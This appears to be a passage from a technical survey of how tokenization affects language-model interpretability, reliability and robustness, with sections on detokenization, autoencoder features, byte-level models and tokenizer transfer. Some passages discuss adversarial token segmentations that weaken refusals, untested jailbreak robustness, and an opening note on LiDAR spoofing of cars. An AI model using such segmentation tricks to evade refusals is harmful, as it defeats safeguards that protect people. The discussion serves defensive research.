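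In a later physical test, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025) addressed the problem of aiming with a system that tracked the car's scanner automatically. The attack made real objects disappear from the scan rather than creating fake ones. It succeeded at least 96% of the time against a car approaching at 60 kilometers an hour, until the car was within its braking distance of 20 meters. Grouping the points differently would not bring back the missing object, because the real points never reach the detector. Protection has to come from the scanner itself or from another sensor, such as a camera.

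## What token boundaries mean for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the computations that produce a model's behavior. Their default unit of analysis is the token, because a language model computes a separate hidden state for every token at every layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so a 13-token sentence produces 416 hidden states, each a list of 4,096 numbers. Most tools, from attention maps to classifiers trained on hidden states, therefore give one result per token.

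A concept can span several tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern, and none of these pieces means "north" or "east". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found much of a model's information about a name such as "The Space Needle", the tower in Seattle, at the last token, "le". This makes sense because a token's hidden state can draw only on the text up to that point, and "Space" could still begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station". Someone who examined only the hidden state at "Space" could wrongly conclude that the model has no information about the tower.

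### How a model reassembles a word

Detokenization is the process inside a model's early layers that combines the pieces of a word into one representation. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, describe it for "unhappiness", split into un, h and appiness:

1. Each token starts as its own embedding, and the one for "appiness" contains nothing about the two tokens before it.
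2. In the first few layers, attention carries information from "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness".
3. The feedforward network, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time, adds a representation of the whole word at that position.
4. Over the next layers, this representation comes to dominate the hidden state at "appiness", and later layers can use it as they would use a single-token word.

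Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the last token's hidden state, a list of numbers, represents the whole word by inserting it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. If the model then writes "unhappiness" in full, the hidden state must identify the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B, this worked for 64% of multi-token words. For another 13% it worked only at some other layer, and for 23% it never worked. The model may have no single representation of those words, or the test may have failed to detect it.

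The researchers also made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last token's hidden state, but only 61% using that of the token before it. So the whole word seems to become recognizable only once the model reaches its last token.

Typos make this harder. When the researchers split common words into unusual pieces, the hidden state at the last piece matched the original word in at least one layer 93% of the time, compared with 66% for misspelled words.

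### Two steps in the early layers

Kaplan and colleagues showed roughly where detokenization happens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the parts of the model that do it. They artificially split single-token words into pieces. Near the end of the model, they measured the similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state of the intact word, with 1 meaning that the two point in exactly the same direction.

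| Split | Similarity to the intact word |
|---|---|
| po + or | 0.91 |
| err + or | 0.48 |
| fo + lder | 0.94 |
| fo + od | 0.51 |

Llama 2 7B reassembles "poor" well and "error" badly. Both end in the token "or", so the difference must come from what attention brings over from "po" or "err". Copying the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run made the model's final representation resemble "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this change closed 53% of the gap between an unaltered failed run and a successful one. In ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", a comparable change closed only 6%, so most of the effect is specific to split words.

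"Folder" and "food" start with the same piece, so attention carries almost the same signal in both runs. Copying that signal between runs closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the second layer's feedforward network closed 53%. Attention thus delivers the information about the earlier piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the last piece. Three attention heads (units that each compute their own attention pattern) delivered most of that information.

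The same division of labor appeared in all twelve models tested, within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. Models that encode the distance between tokens needed one to five layers. Models that learn an embedding for each absolute position needed five to ten, perhaps because their attention can't pick out the preceding token as directly. Longer words also took more layers, with their middle tokens passing information along.

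Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the first step without running a model. They used GPT-2's weights to calculate which earlier tokens each first-layer attention head would attend to most. For "tarian", one head's highest-scoring token was "Liber". Another head linked "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", which suggests that names spanning several words go through a similar process.

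The two larger studies differ on the second step. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue against a simple lookup because the result changed smoothly when they scaled the feedforward network's output up or down. But scaling a looked-up vector might also change the result smoothly, so this test doesn't rule out a simple lookup.

### Predicting whether reassembly will succeed

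Busigin and Pinter also used hidden states from an early layer to predict whether the model would reassemble a split word. They averaged the hidden states for the most successful fifth of splits and for the least successful fifth, then subtracted one average from the other. A new split scores high if its hidden state points in the direction of the difference.

They measured the predictor with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.1, the success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

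For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in natural text. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in natural text. These scores are somewhat inflated because leaving out the middle 60% of splits removes the hardest cases. The experiments also covered only words that have their own token. This excluded the rare words and names that a tokenizer always splits, which have no intact version for comparison. Detokenization matters most for these words.

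The similarity measure reflects the model's behavior. When the split and intact versions were most similar, the model predicted the same next token for both 78% of the time, compared with 24% when they were least similar. But the model may still treat a well-recovered word differently from the intact one. Jain and colleagues found that, with programming prompts, differences between segmentations persist in the last layer.

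### What happens to the separate pieces

The pieces of a word become harder to find in a model's hidden states once the model has combined them. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the current token or one of its neighbors from a hidden state in Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, classifiers applied to the hidden state at "Wars" would soon fail to identify "Star" as the previous token, or even "Wars" as the current one.

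Information about a word's tokens may not be completely gone. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, Llama 2 could write out every token of many words from the last hidden state alone. If the hidden state represents the word, the model can presumably reconstruct its tokens, even if a simple classifier can no longer read them from that state.

Feucht and colleagues used this loss to look for each model's implicit vocabulary, the multi-token strings it treats as single units. They searched for sequences in which information about the tokens inside the sequence faded but information about the tokens outside it did not. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 such sequences for Llama 2, 45% of them split words or names. For Llama 3 they found about 900, and only 5% were split words or names. The rest included phrases such as "gold medalists". Llama 3's token vocabulary is four times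 as large as Llama 2's, so more words have their own token. The method missed most known words and names, so a string's absence from the list is only weak evidence about how the model treats it.

### Features that track tokens instead of ideas

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a hidden state into parts that people may be able to interpret. It approximates a hidden state h as a sum of learned directions:

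h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, zᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum close to h while keeping most of the zᵢ at zero. In one recent setup, h has 4,096 numbers and there are 65,536 features, of which about 128 are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

The usual training method treats every token position as a separate example, so common tokens appear very often. The autoencoder can reduce its error efficiently by giving them their own features. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a set of GPT-2 autoencoders mainly reconstruct common single tokens. The paper adds a table that supplies a baseline reconstruction for each token, leaving the features to represent what the context adds. With the table, fewer than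 5% of features responded strongly to any single token.

Estimates of this kind depend on the definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied GPT-2 autoencoders of the same family but counted only features that respond mainly to one complete word. They found 364 among 294,912 features, and 91% of those were in the first layer. Results also depend on the autoencoder. Removing such a feature usually lowered the model's score for the corresponding token, but with one family of autoencoders the token returned to nearly its previous rank 96% to 98% of the time.

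A feature's label can therefore overstate what the feature detects. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) began with features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few tokens associated with these features, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They tested the remaining features with misleading examples and paraphrases, and found none that reliably tracked reasoning.

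*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the language model used for labeling had trouble with features linked to unrelated word fragments. Glitch tokens can also produce odd results because their activations are unusual.

One alternative is to analyze longer stretches of text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged the hidden states of 32 to 512 tokens before passing them to the autoencoder. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level version. The new features also detected 66% of passages in which a writer abandons one plan for another, even without cue words like "wait", while the token-level features detected under 5%. However, an average can't show which word in the passage mattered.

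Token-level features can still capture meaning. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares the features that Gemma 3 models activate for the same sentence in each. The two versions share no tokens. Feature overlap, the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for either, averaged 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. For the same sentence, overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

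The test used only 30 sets of sentences and looked only at the final token, where the model has already read the whole sentence. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a later study with 300 sentence pairs, found that the same text took about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin script, but that this difference did not explain how much the features overlapped. So token boundaries influence which features an autoencoder learns, but it can still find features that activate even when all the tokens change.

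### When saved text no longer matches the model's tokens

Researchers often save a model's output as text and tokenize it again for analysis. The tokenizer then produces the canonical segmentation, but the model may have generated the same text using different tokens.

In the discussion of *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, an August 2026 research agenda, one participant described a tiny model built to show the problem. It adds numbers written backwards and padded with zeros, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes 750 + 860 = 521. The model writes the answer one digit at a time:

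| Step | Calculation | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 8 = 15, carry 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, carry 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

The tokenizer has a single token for 521. If someone saves the text and tokenizes it again, the three steps that generated it become one, and the sequence shrinks from 13 tokens to 7. The model then seems to have added two three-digit numbers in a single step, which it is too small to do. Anyone looking for the carry in its hidden states would be examining positions that didn't exist in the original run. Because the model was trained to behave this way, the example shows how an analysis can go wrong but doesn't measure how often that happens.

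Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often converting a model's output to text and back changes its tokens. Across four models, up to 5.2% of outputs changed, but at most 0.08% of tokens did. The share of outputs matters more for analysis by position, because if one early token becomes two, every later token moves by one place and measurements saved by position no longer match the text.

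The risk is higher when software forces a model to follow a format such as JSON, because the software may allow any token that fits the required text. In an example from *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026), a model wrote "house" as h, ous and e and used about 40% more tokens overall. Mismatches also tend to cluster. In preliminary experiments in the August agenda, each non-canonical token made the odds of another in the next word 1.9 to 3.2 times as high, so a low average rate can hide a few outputs with many mismatches.

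A mismatch can also affect training. In one form of reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and trains on them according to whether they are correct. Dong and Qin split about one token in 25 without changing the text, which changed the update to a small model's weights by about 56% as much as using a different batch of answers did. The result shows that training is sensitive to segmentation, but even their lowest rate of splitting was nearly 40 times the highest rate they found in ordinary outputs, so it doesn't show that normal mismatches do much harm.

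### Image patches that stop describing their place

Image models have a similar problem with location. An attention map shows how much weight a model gives to each patch, and people often use it to see which part of an image influenced the result. In some Vision Transformers, a few patches have hidden states with abnormally large values. These patches receive far more attention than their content warrants, so a map might highlight blank wall instead of the object in front of it.

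*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed adding register tokens, extra inputs that don't correspond to any part of the image. Three kinds of model trained with registers no longer had the abnormally large patches, presumably because the registers could hold that information instead.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided the expense of retraining a large model. They traced the large values to a small set of neurons and redirected those neurons' output to one extra, untrained token while the model was running. This produced cleaner attention maps and results comparable to those of models trained with registers. Cleaner maps are easier to read but still show only where attention went, so a researcher has to change or remove a patch to learn whether it affected the answer.

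### What to record and check

The most useful record is the exact sequence of token IDs that the model received and produced, saved with the hidden states. The text alone isn't enough, because nobody can recover the original segmentation from it with certainty. Researchers should also record the tokenizer version and chat template.

If only text is available, regenerating the output and saving the tokens is safer than tokenizing the old transcript. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes another option, canonical generation, which prevents a model from producing non-canonical token sequences. But it changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, so it isn't suitable for studying how the model normally behaves.

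When a word or name spans several tokens, an analyst should say which position each measurement comes from and compare the last token with the others. If the word also has a single-token form, running both versions shows whether a result depends on the split. The analyst should also test a proposed feature by adding its most typical tokens to unrelated text and by rewording relevant text to leave them out. If the feature activates on the unrelated text but not on the reworded text, its label should name the tokens rather than the idea. For images, plotting the magnitude of each patch's hidden state before drawing an attention map will reveal any abnormal patches.

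## Changing the encoding to make models more reliable

Developers can change the encoding in several ways, from cleaning up text before the tokenizer splits it to removing the tokenizer altogether. The changes that take few resources fix narrow problems, while those that take more mostly help models spell and handle unusual text. Very little evidence exists on how any of these changes affects refusals.

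### Cleaning up the text first

Normalization takes very little compute. In TokSuite, a model whose tokenizer applied NFKC avoided most of the accuracy loss that the other models had on styled letters. TokSuite didn't measure refusals, but a model should refuse a harmful request in circled letters as often as the same request in plain text if normalization converts the letters first, because the model then receives the same tokens for both.

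Normalization erases distinctions that sometimes matter. NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. Removing accents turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). But Alqahtani and colleagues point out that rewriting "coöperate" as "cooperate" avoids inconsistent splits in historical and scanned text.

NFKC doesn't correct typos or convert lookalike letters, so a Cyrillic "а" in an English word still produces unusual tokens. Software could replace such letters with Latin ones, but doing so everywhere would corrupt ordinary Russian.

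### Training on varied splits

Instead of making the input more uniform, a developer can train the model on several segmentations of the same text. BPE-dropout does this by skipping merges at random. The toy tokenizer from the start of this report builds "hugs" with two merges, first u + g and then h + ug. If it skips each merge 10% of the time, the word comes out in three ways:

| Tokens | What the tokenizer did | Probability |
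|---|---|---|
| hug + s | applied both merges | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| h + ug + s | skipped the second merge | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
| h + u + g + s | skipped the first merge, which rules out the second | 10% |

After training, the tokenizer goes back to the canonical segmentation, so the method adds no cost when people use the model.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested a related approach called StochasTok, which starts from canonical tokens and repeatedly splits one in two. This can't reach every segmentation. In their example, two-way splits can't produce re + vol + ution from "revolution" because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. The researchers therefore also built a version that samples evenly from all segmentations with a given number of extra tokens.

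The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94.0% of test questions correctly with canonical tokens and 64.2% with random segmentations. After fine-tuning on evenly sampled segmentations, the scores were 94.8% and 97.6%. They also searched for segmentations that would cause wrong answers, using the method that Geh and colleagues had used against refusals. These segmentations reduced accuracy to 6.1% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.6% for the model fine-tuned on evenly sampled segmentations.

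These gains probably overstate the benefit for other tasks, because finer splits reveal the letters that the questions are about. That would also explain why the model did better on random segmentations than on canonical ones. On general benchmarks, Steger and colleagues tried the weaker method of putting ten worked examples in an eight-billion-parameter model's prompt, without changing its weights. Random segmentation lowered the model's score on easy science questions by 6.8 points when the examples were split normally, but by only 2.4 points when they were split randomly.

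The main drawback is longer training sequences. The setting that produced the 97.6% score adds one split per original token, which doubles the sequence length. Half as many splits worked nearly as well. Varying the splits during pretraining alone gave a very small model only mild protection.

Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, not refusals. If a developer varies the splits in ordinary training but not in refusal training, the model could get better at understanding oddly split harmful requests without getting better at refusing them. Varying the splits in both may not be enough either, since Li and colleagues' models refused more harmless requests after fine-tuning on fragmented prompts.

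### Embeddings that contain the spelling

Another option is to keep the tokenizer and change what the model receives for each token. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) replaces the learned embedding table with a calculation from the token's bytes. The method represents each token as a grid with a row for every byte value and a column for every position in the token. The token "run" marks r in the first column, u in the second and n in the third, and the token "runs" adds an s in the fourth. After an adjustment for the token's length, a matrix turns the grid into an embedding. This matrix is the only part of the calculation that training changes, so tokens with similar spellings start out with similar embeddings.

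Shravan compared this with a standard embedding table in a small GPT-2-style model of 124 million parameters, training each version three times. The new embeddings lowered prediction loss by 2.5% and made the model somewhat less sensitive to typos. A one-character typo left the most likely next token unchanged in 55.5% of 110 test prompts, compared with 47.3% for the standard table, a difference of only nine prompts.

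Part of the lower loss could come from the new model's separate output table, which was free to specialize. The ordinary model shared one table between input and output, which the new method doesn't allow. The new method also starts unrelated words with similar spellings, such as "nation" and "notion", close together, so later layers have to separate them.

The method doesn't change how the tokenizer splits text, so a typo still breaks a word into different pieces. It might help with glitch tokens, because even a token that never appeared in training would get an embedding based on its spelling. But that token's entry in the output table would still be untrained. The controlled comparison used base models, which have had no refusal training, so it can't show any effect on refusals.

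### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary, so it has no under-trained vocabulary entries of the usual kind, and an attacker has no alternative segmentations to choose from. A typo changes only the bytes it touches. However, byte sequences are longer than token sequences. The English sentence from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that takes 13 tokens takes 63 bytes. With nearly five times as many positions, standard attention has to make about 23 times as many comparisons.

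The Amharic version goes from about 88 tokens to 114 bytes, but its length relative to the English version falls from 6.8 times to 1.8 times. Bytes narrow the gap between languages mainly by making English longer. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) caution that some inequality may remain because UTF-8 was designed mainly for the Latin script.

An ordinary model fed raw bytes wastes much of its computation on easy predictions, such as the last letters of a word. Most byte-level models therefore shorten the sequence inside the network, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). A small encoder combines neighboring bytes into patches, a large model processes the patches, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes.

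The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding*, explain that a small language model supplies the measure of difficulty, which is the entropy of its next-byte prediction. Here is how that could work for "Hello world", with made-up entropies and a threshold of 2 bits:

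| Text so far | Next byte | Entropy (bits) | New patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | space | 1.2 | no |
| "Hello " | w | 4.5 | yes |
| "Hello w" | o | 1.6 | no |
| "Hello wo" | r | 0.7 | no |
| "Hello wor" | l | 0.3 | no |
| "Hello worl" | d | 0.1 | no |

Many words can follow "Hello ", but few begin with "wor", so the large model processes two patches, "Hello " and "world", instead of 11 bytes.

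Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which learns its boundaries along with everything else. From the encoder's output, it computes one list of numbers for the current byte and one for the byte before it, and compares their directions:

boundary score = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity)

A new chunk starts when the score is at least 0.5. For example, a similarity of 0.6 gives a score of 0.2, so the chunk continues, while a similarity of −0.4 gives a score of 0.7, so a new chunk starts. A yes-or-no decision is hard to train because a slight change in the score usually has no effect. H-Net addresses this by blending chunks that have uncertain boundaries with earlier ones, so that small changes in the score affect the result. It can also repeat the process to group chunks into larger ones.

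### Bytes against tokens on equal budgets

Hwang and colleagues trained H-Net and a token-based model on the same text with the same amount of computation. In the larger comparison, H-Net with two levels of chunks averaged 58.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for the token-based model. H-Net had more parameters (1.6 billion against 1.3 billion) but used them less often. In a smaller comparison, an ordinary Transformer that read bytes without grouping them scored 44.1%, compared with 53.3% for the token-based model.

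They also altered the text of HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the right ending for a short passage from four options. Neither model had trained on deliberately altered text.

| HellaSwag text | Token-based model | H-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Some letters repeated | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Some letters missing | 30.7% | 34.7% |
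| Capitals with spaces between letters | 31.6% | 31.1% |

H-Net averaged 40.9% over the five alterations and the token-based model averaged 32.3%, but about four fifths of the difference came from the two capitalization tests. When letters were missing, H-Net scored less than ten points above guessing, so direct access to the bytes doesn't make a model immune to misspelling.

Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, got a less favorable result. They trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes, one with an 8,000-entry BPE vocabulary and one with fixed patches of four bytes. The BPE model had 5.2% fewer bits per byte overall and recalled more facts (16.5% against 7.0%). After equal fine-tuning, the byte model did better on character tasks (53.7% against 40.0%).

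Differences in chunking and training length help reconcile the two studies. Fixed patches cut words in arbitrary places, and Hwang and colleagues also found that fixed chunks did worse than learned ones. The byte model's disadvantage shrank from 0.113 bits per byte after 2 billion bytes of training to 0.048 at the end, while the larger two-level H-Net overtook the token-based model only after about 30 billion. Maliyawala and Lisal also show that the length of test passages can easily distort such comparisons. On program code, their BPE model scored 0.600 bits per byte and the byte model 0.656. When they gave the BPE model longer passages than it had trained on, its score worsened to 0.843, which would have made the byte model look better.

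Whether byte or token models predict text better depends on whether they are matched by parameters or by computation. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared token models with byte models that have no built-in grouping. The byte models predicted text better with the same number of parameters, but the token models did better with the same amount of computation. Running the token models' layers four times over removed most of the byte models' advantage, so that advantage came largely from extra computation.

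But the byte models were better at spelling. On CUTE, the benchmark of character tasks, the smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.2%, while the largest token model, with 3 billion, scored 80.8%. The byte models were also better at reading text in images.

Newer H-Nets may now need less compute than token-based models. *From Tokens to Bytes I*, published in October 2026 by Cartesia, a company where two of H-Net's developers worked, reports that these H-Nets need up to three to five times less compute than comparable token-based models. It also reports that one H-Net matched an open three-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the compute and data. The first figure is the better guide to the effect of the encoding because it comes from a controlled series of models, while the second comes from a comparison with another developer's model, which can also reflect differences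 in training data and methods.

### Larger byte-level models and what nobody has measured

The Byte Latent Transformer study trained byte-level models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes of text, and they could match token-based models that used the same amount of computation. The largest byte-level model described publicly so far seems to be a 70-billion-parameter one from the German company Aleph Alpha. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) describes how the company converted the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 to byte-level models and trained a separate 7B model from scratch on nearly 4 trillion words. The converted models beat the originals on most benchmarks, but the developers didn't optimize for code or math and did little testing of either.

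These models still split text by a fixed rule. Aleph Alpha explains that the software first divides text into words as the Unicode standard defines them, and an encoder then turns each word's bytes into one embedding.

No published study seems to compare refusals or jailbreak rates between a byte-level model and a matched token-based one, so nobody knows whether removing the tokenizer would make refusals more robust to misspelled requests. Either way, attackers could still use persuasive text and fake reasoning.

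Wang and colleagues found some evidence on interpretability when they had a one-billion-parameter byte model copy strings of words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, its attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, as if the model had gathered each word's information there. When they made seven of its 28 layers work only on averages of about four bytes, performance barely changed, though the same change badly damaged a token model.

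Byte-level models also build word-like units, but an analyst has to find them. For a 63-byte sentence, a 32-layer model produces 2,016 hidden states if it processes each byte separately, compared with 416 if it processes the sentence as 13 tokens. H-Net's units are easier to inspect because their boundaries are explicit. It often groups phrases like "such as" into one chunk. An analyst can see from the boundaries what the model grouped, but not what it does with the group.

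### Converting a model after training

Retraining a large model just to change its tokenizer would be extremely expensive. Tokenizer transfer keeps most of the trained weights and replaces only what depends on the old vocabulary. The main difficulty is that the new tokens have no trained embeddings. A common approach is to start each new token with the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that spell it, then train further.

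Minixhofer and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this to turn Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model called Bolmo. They first froze the main part of the model and trained small new components to reproduce what the old tokenizer and embeddings had supplied. Then they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of the amount typically used in pretraining. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that *Nature* published the method in October 2026.

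| Tasks | Olmo 3 7B (tokens) | Bolmo 7B (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and spelling | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Math | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Science multiple choice | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Other multiple choice | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Open-ended questions | 72.4 | 70.9 |

The conversion kept most of the original model's ability, although its math score fell by more than six points. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the continued training rather than to the switch to bytes.

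Bolmo's spelling result is also partly due to its training data, which included 75 million tokens of spelling exercises. Three earlier byte-level models of similar size scored between 47.3 and 49.3 on the spelling tasks, below the token-based Olmo 3. But Bolmo did better than a version of Olmo 3 that had continued training on the same data, so both the byte-level encoding and the exercises seem to matter.

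Instruction tuning can also carry over to a converted model. Minixhofer and colleagues merged the weights of an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 into Bolmo, which made Bolmo better at following instructions without further training. Their instruction-following benchmark doesn't measure whether refusals carry over, so a developer who converts a model should repeat its safety tests.

Another approach is to train a new byte-level model, the student, to imitate a larger token-based one. According to henry (2026), in *Meta新研究*, researchers at Meta and the University of Washington do this by converting the larger model's token probabilities into byte probabilities. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens at each step, so developers usually save probabilities for only the most likely ones, but the full distribution over 256 bytes is small enough to keep. Extrapolating from smaller training runs, the researchers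 predict that with enough computation, the byte-level student's accuracy would level off four points higher than a token-level student's.

Some problems don't require conversion. Byte-by-byte sampling fixes errors caused by prompts that stop mid-word, and GlitchPatch repairs most glitch tokens, both without changing the model's weights.

### Turning text into pictures

The most radical change is to render the text as an image and process it in patches with a vision model. Letters with similar shapes then produce similar input, whatever their Unicode numbers, and no script needs its own vocabulary entries. In the letter-counting experiment from *See the Text*, the gain was only about six points.

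Whether rendering text as an image saves tokens depends on the language. A full page that Claude's standard tier shrinks to 924 by 1,307 pixels takes 33 × 47 = 1,551 visual tokens. If the page holds 500 English words, the same content as text would take roughly 650 tokens, so the image uses more than twice as many. An Amharic translation that needs 6.8 times as many tokens as the English would take about 4,400 as text, but still 1,551 as an image if it fit on the page. That saving would only be useful if the model could read Amharic script well in images.

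Giving a model text as pictures also brings back the problems of image encoding. Shrinking the image can erase small text, and the model may misread characters that a tokenizer would have preserved exactly. This is a serious drawback for passwords, code and long numbers. There seems to be no controlled test of how refusals change when a model reads all its text as images. In some models, refusals carried over poorly from written to spoken requests, which is a reason for caution.

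### How much attention tokenizers deserve

Alqahtani and colleagues argue that developers should design the tokenizer together with the model instead of inheriting one by default. They want developers to state the intended languages and uses, test existing tokenizers against them, and publish the reasons for their choice and its known weaknesses. A poor choice keeps costing money for as long as the model is in use, because every query in a badly served language takes extra tokens. The researchers also consider tokenization part of a model's security, and call for developers to include it in adversarial testing and track tokenizer versions.

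Their paper responds to several objections, including the claim that bytes make tokenizer design unnecessary. In their view, bytes only shift the problem to the model, which then has to find words and other structure by itself. Aleph Alpha's splitting rule and the Byte Latent Transformer's entropy threshold support this, since both are design decisions about where to divide the text. However, the paper contains no new experiments and presents its claims as hypotheses.

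One argument against prioritizing tokenizers is that capable models cope well with odd input. Some models lose little accuracy when text is split at random, and further training on noisy text makes models less sensitive to typos without changing the tokenizer. Lopardo and colleagues also found that researchers have no dependable way to pick a better tokenizer in advance. A new tokenizer also makes it harder to reuse existing models and tools. Alqahtani and colleagues accept that reusing a mature tokenizer is often reasonable, but want developers to check that it suits the new model.

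The first objection is stronger for ordinary accuracy than for safety. A model may understand a harmful request that is split into unusual tokens but still fail to refuse it, so a model with good benchmark scores can still have this problem. But this is a better reason to test refusals on unusual input than to replace the tokenizer, because no one has shown that a different encoding makes refusals more reliable overall.

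Much of what Alqahtani and colleagues recommend doesn't require a new tokenizer. Developers can check their existing models for under-trained tokens, compare token counts across languages and test how the models handle special tokens. These checks require few resources and address failures that other researchers have measured.
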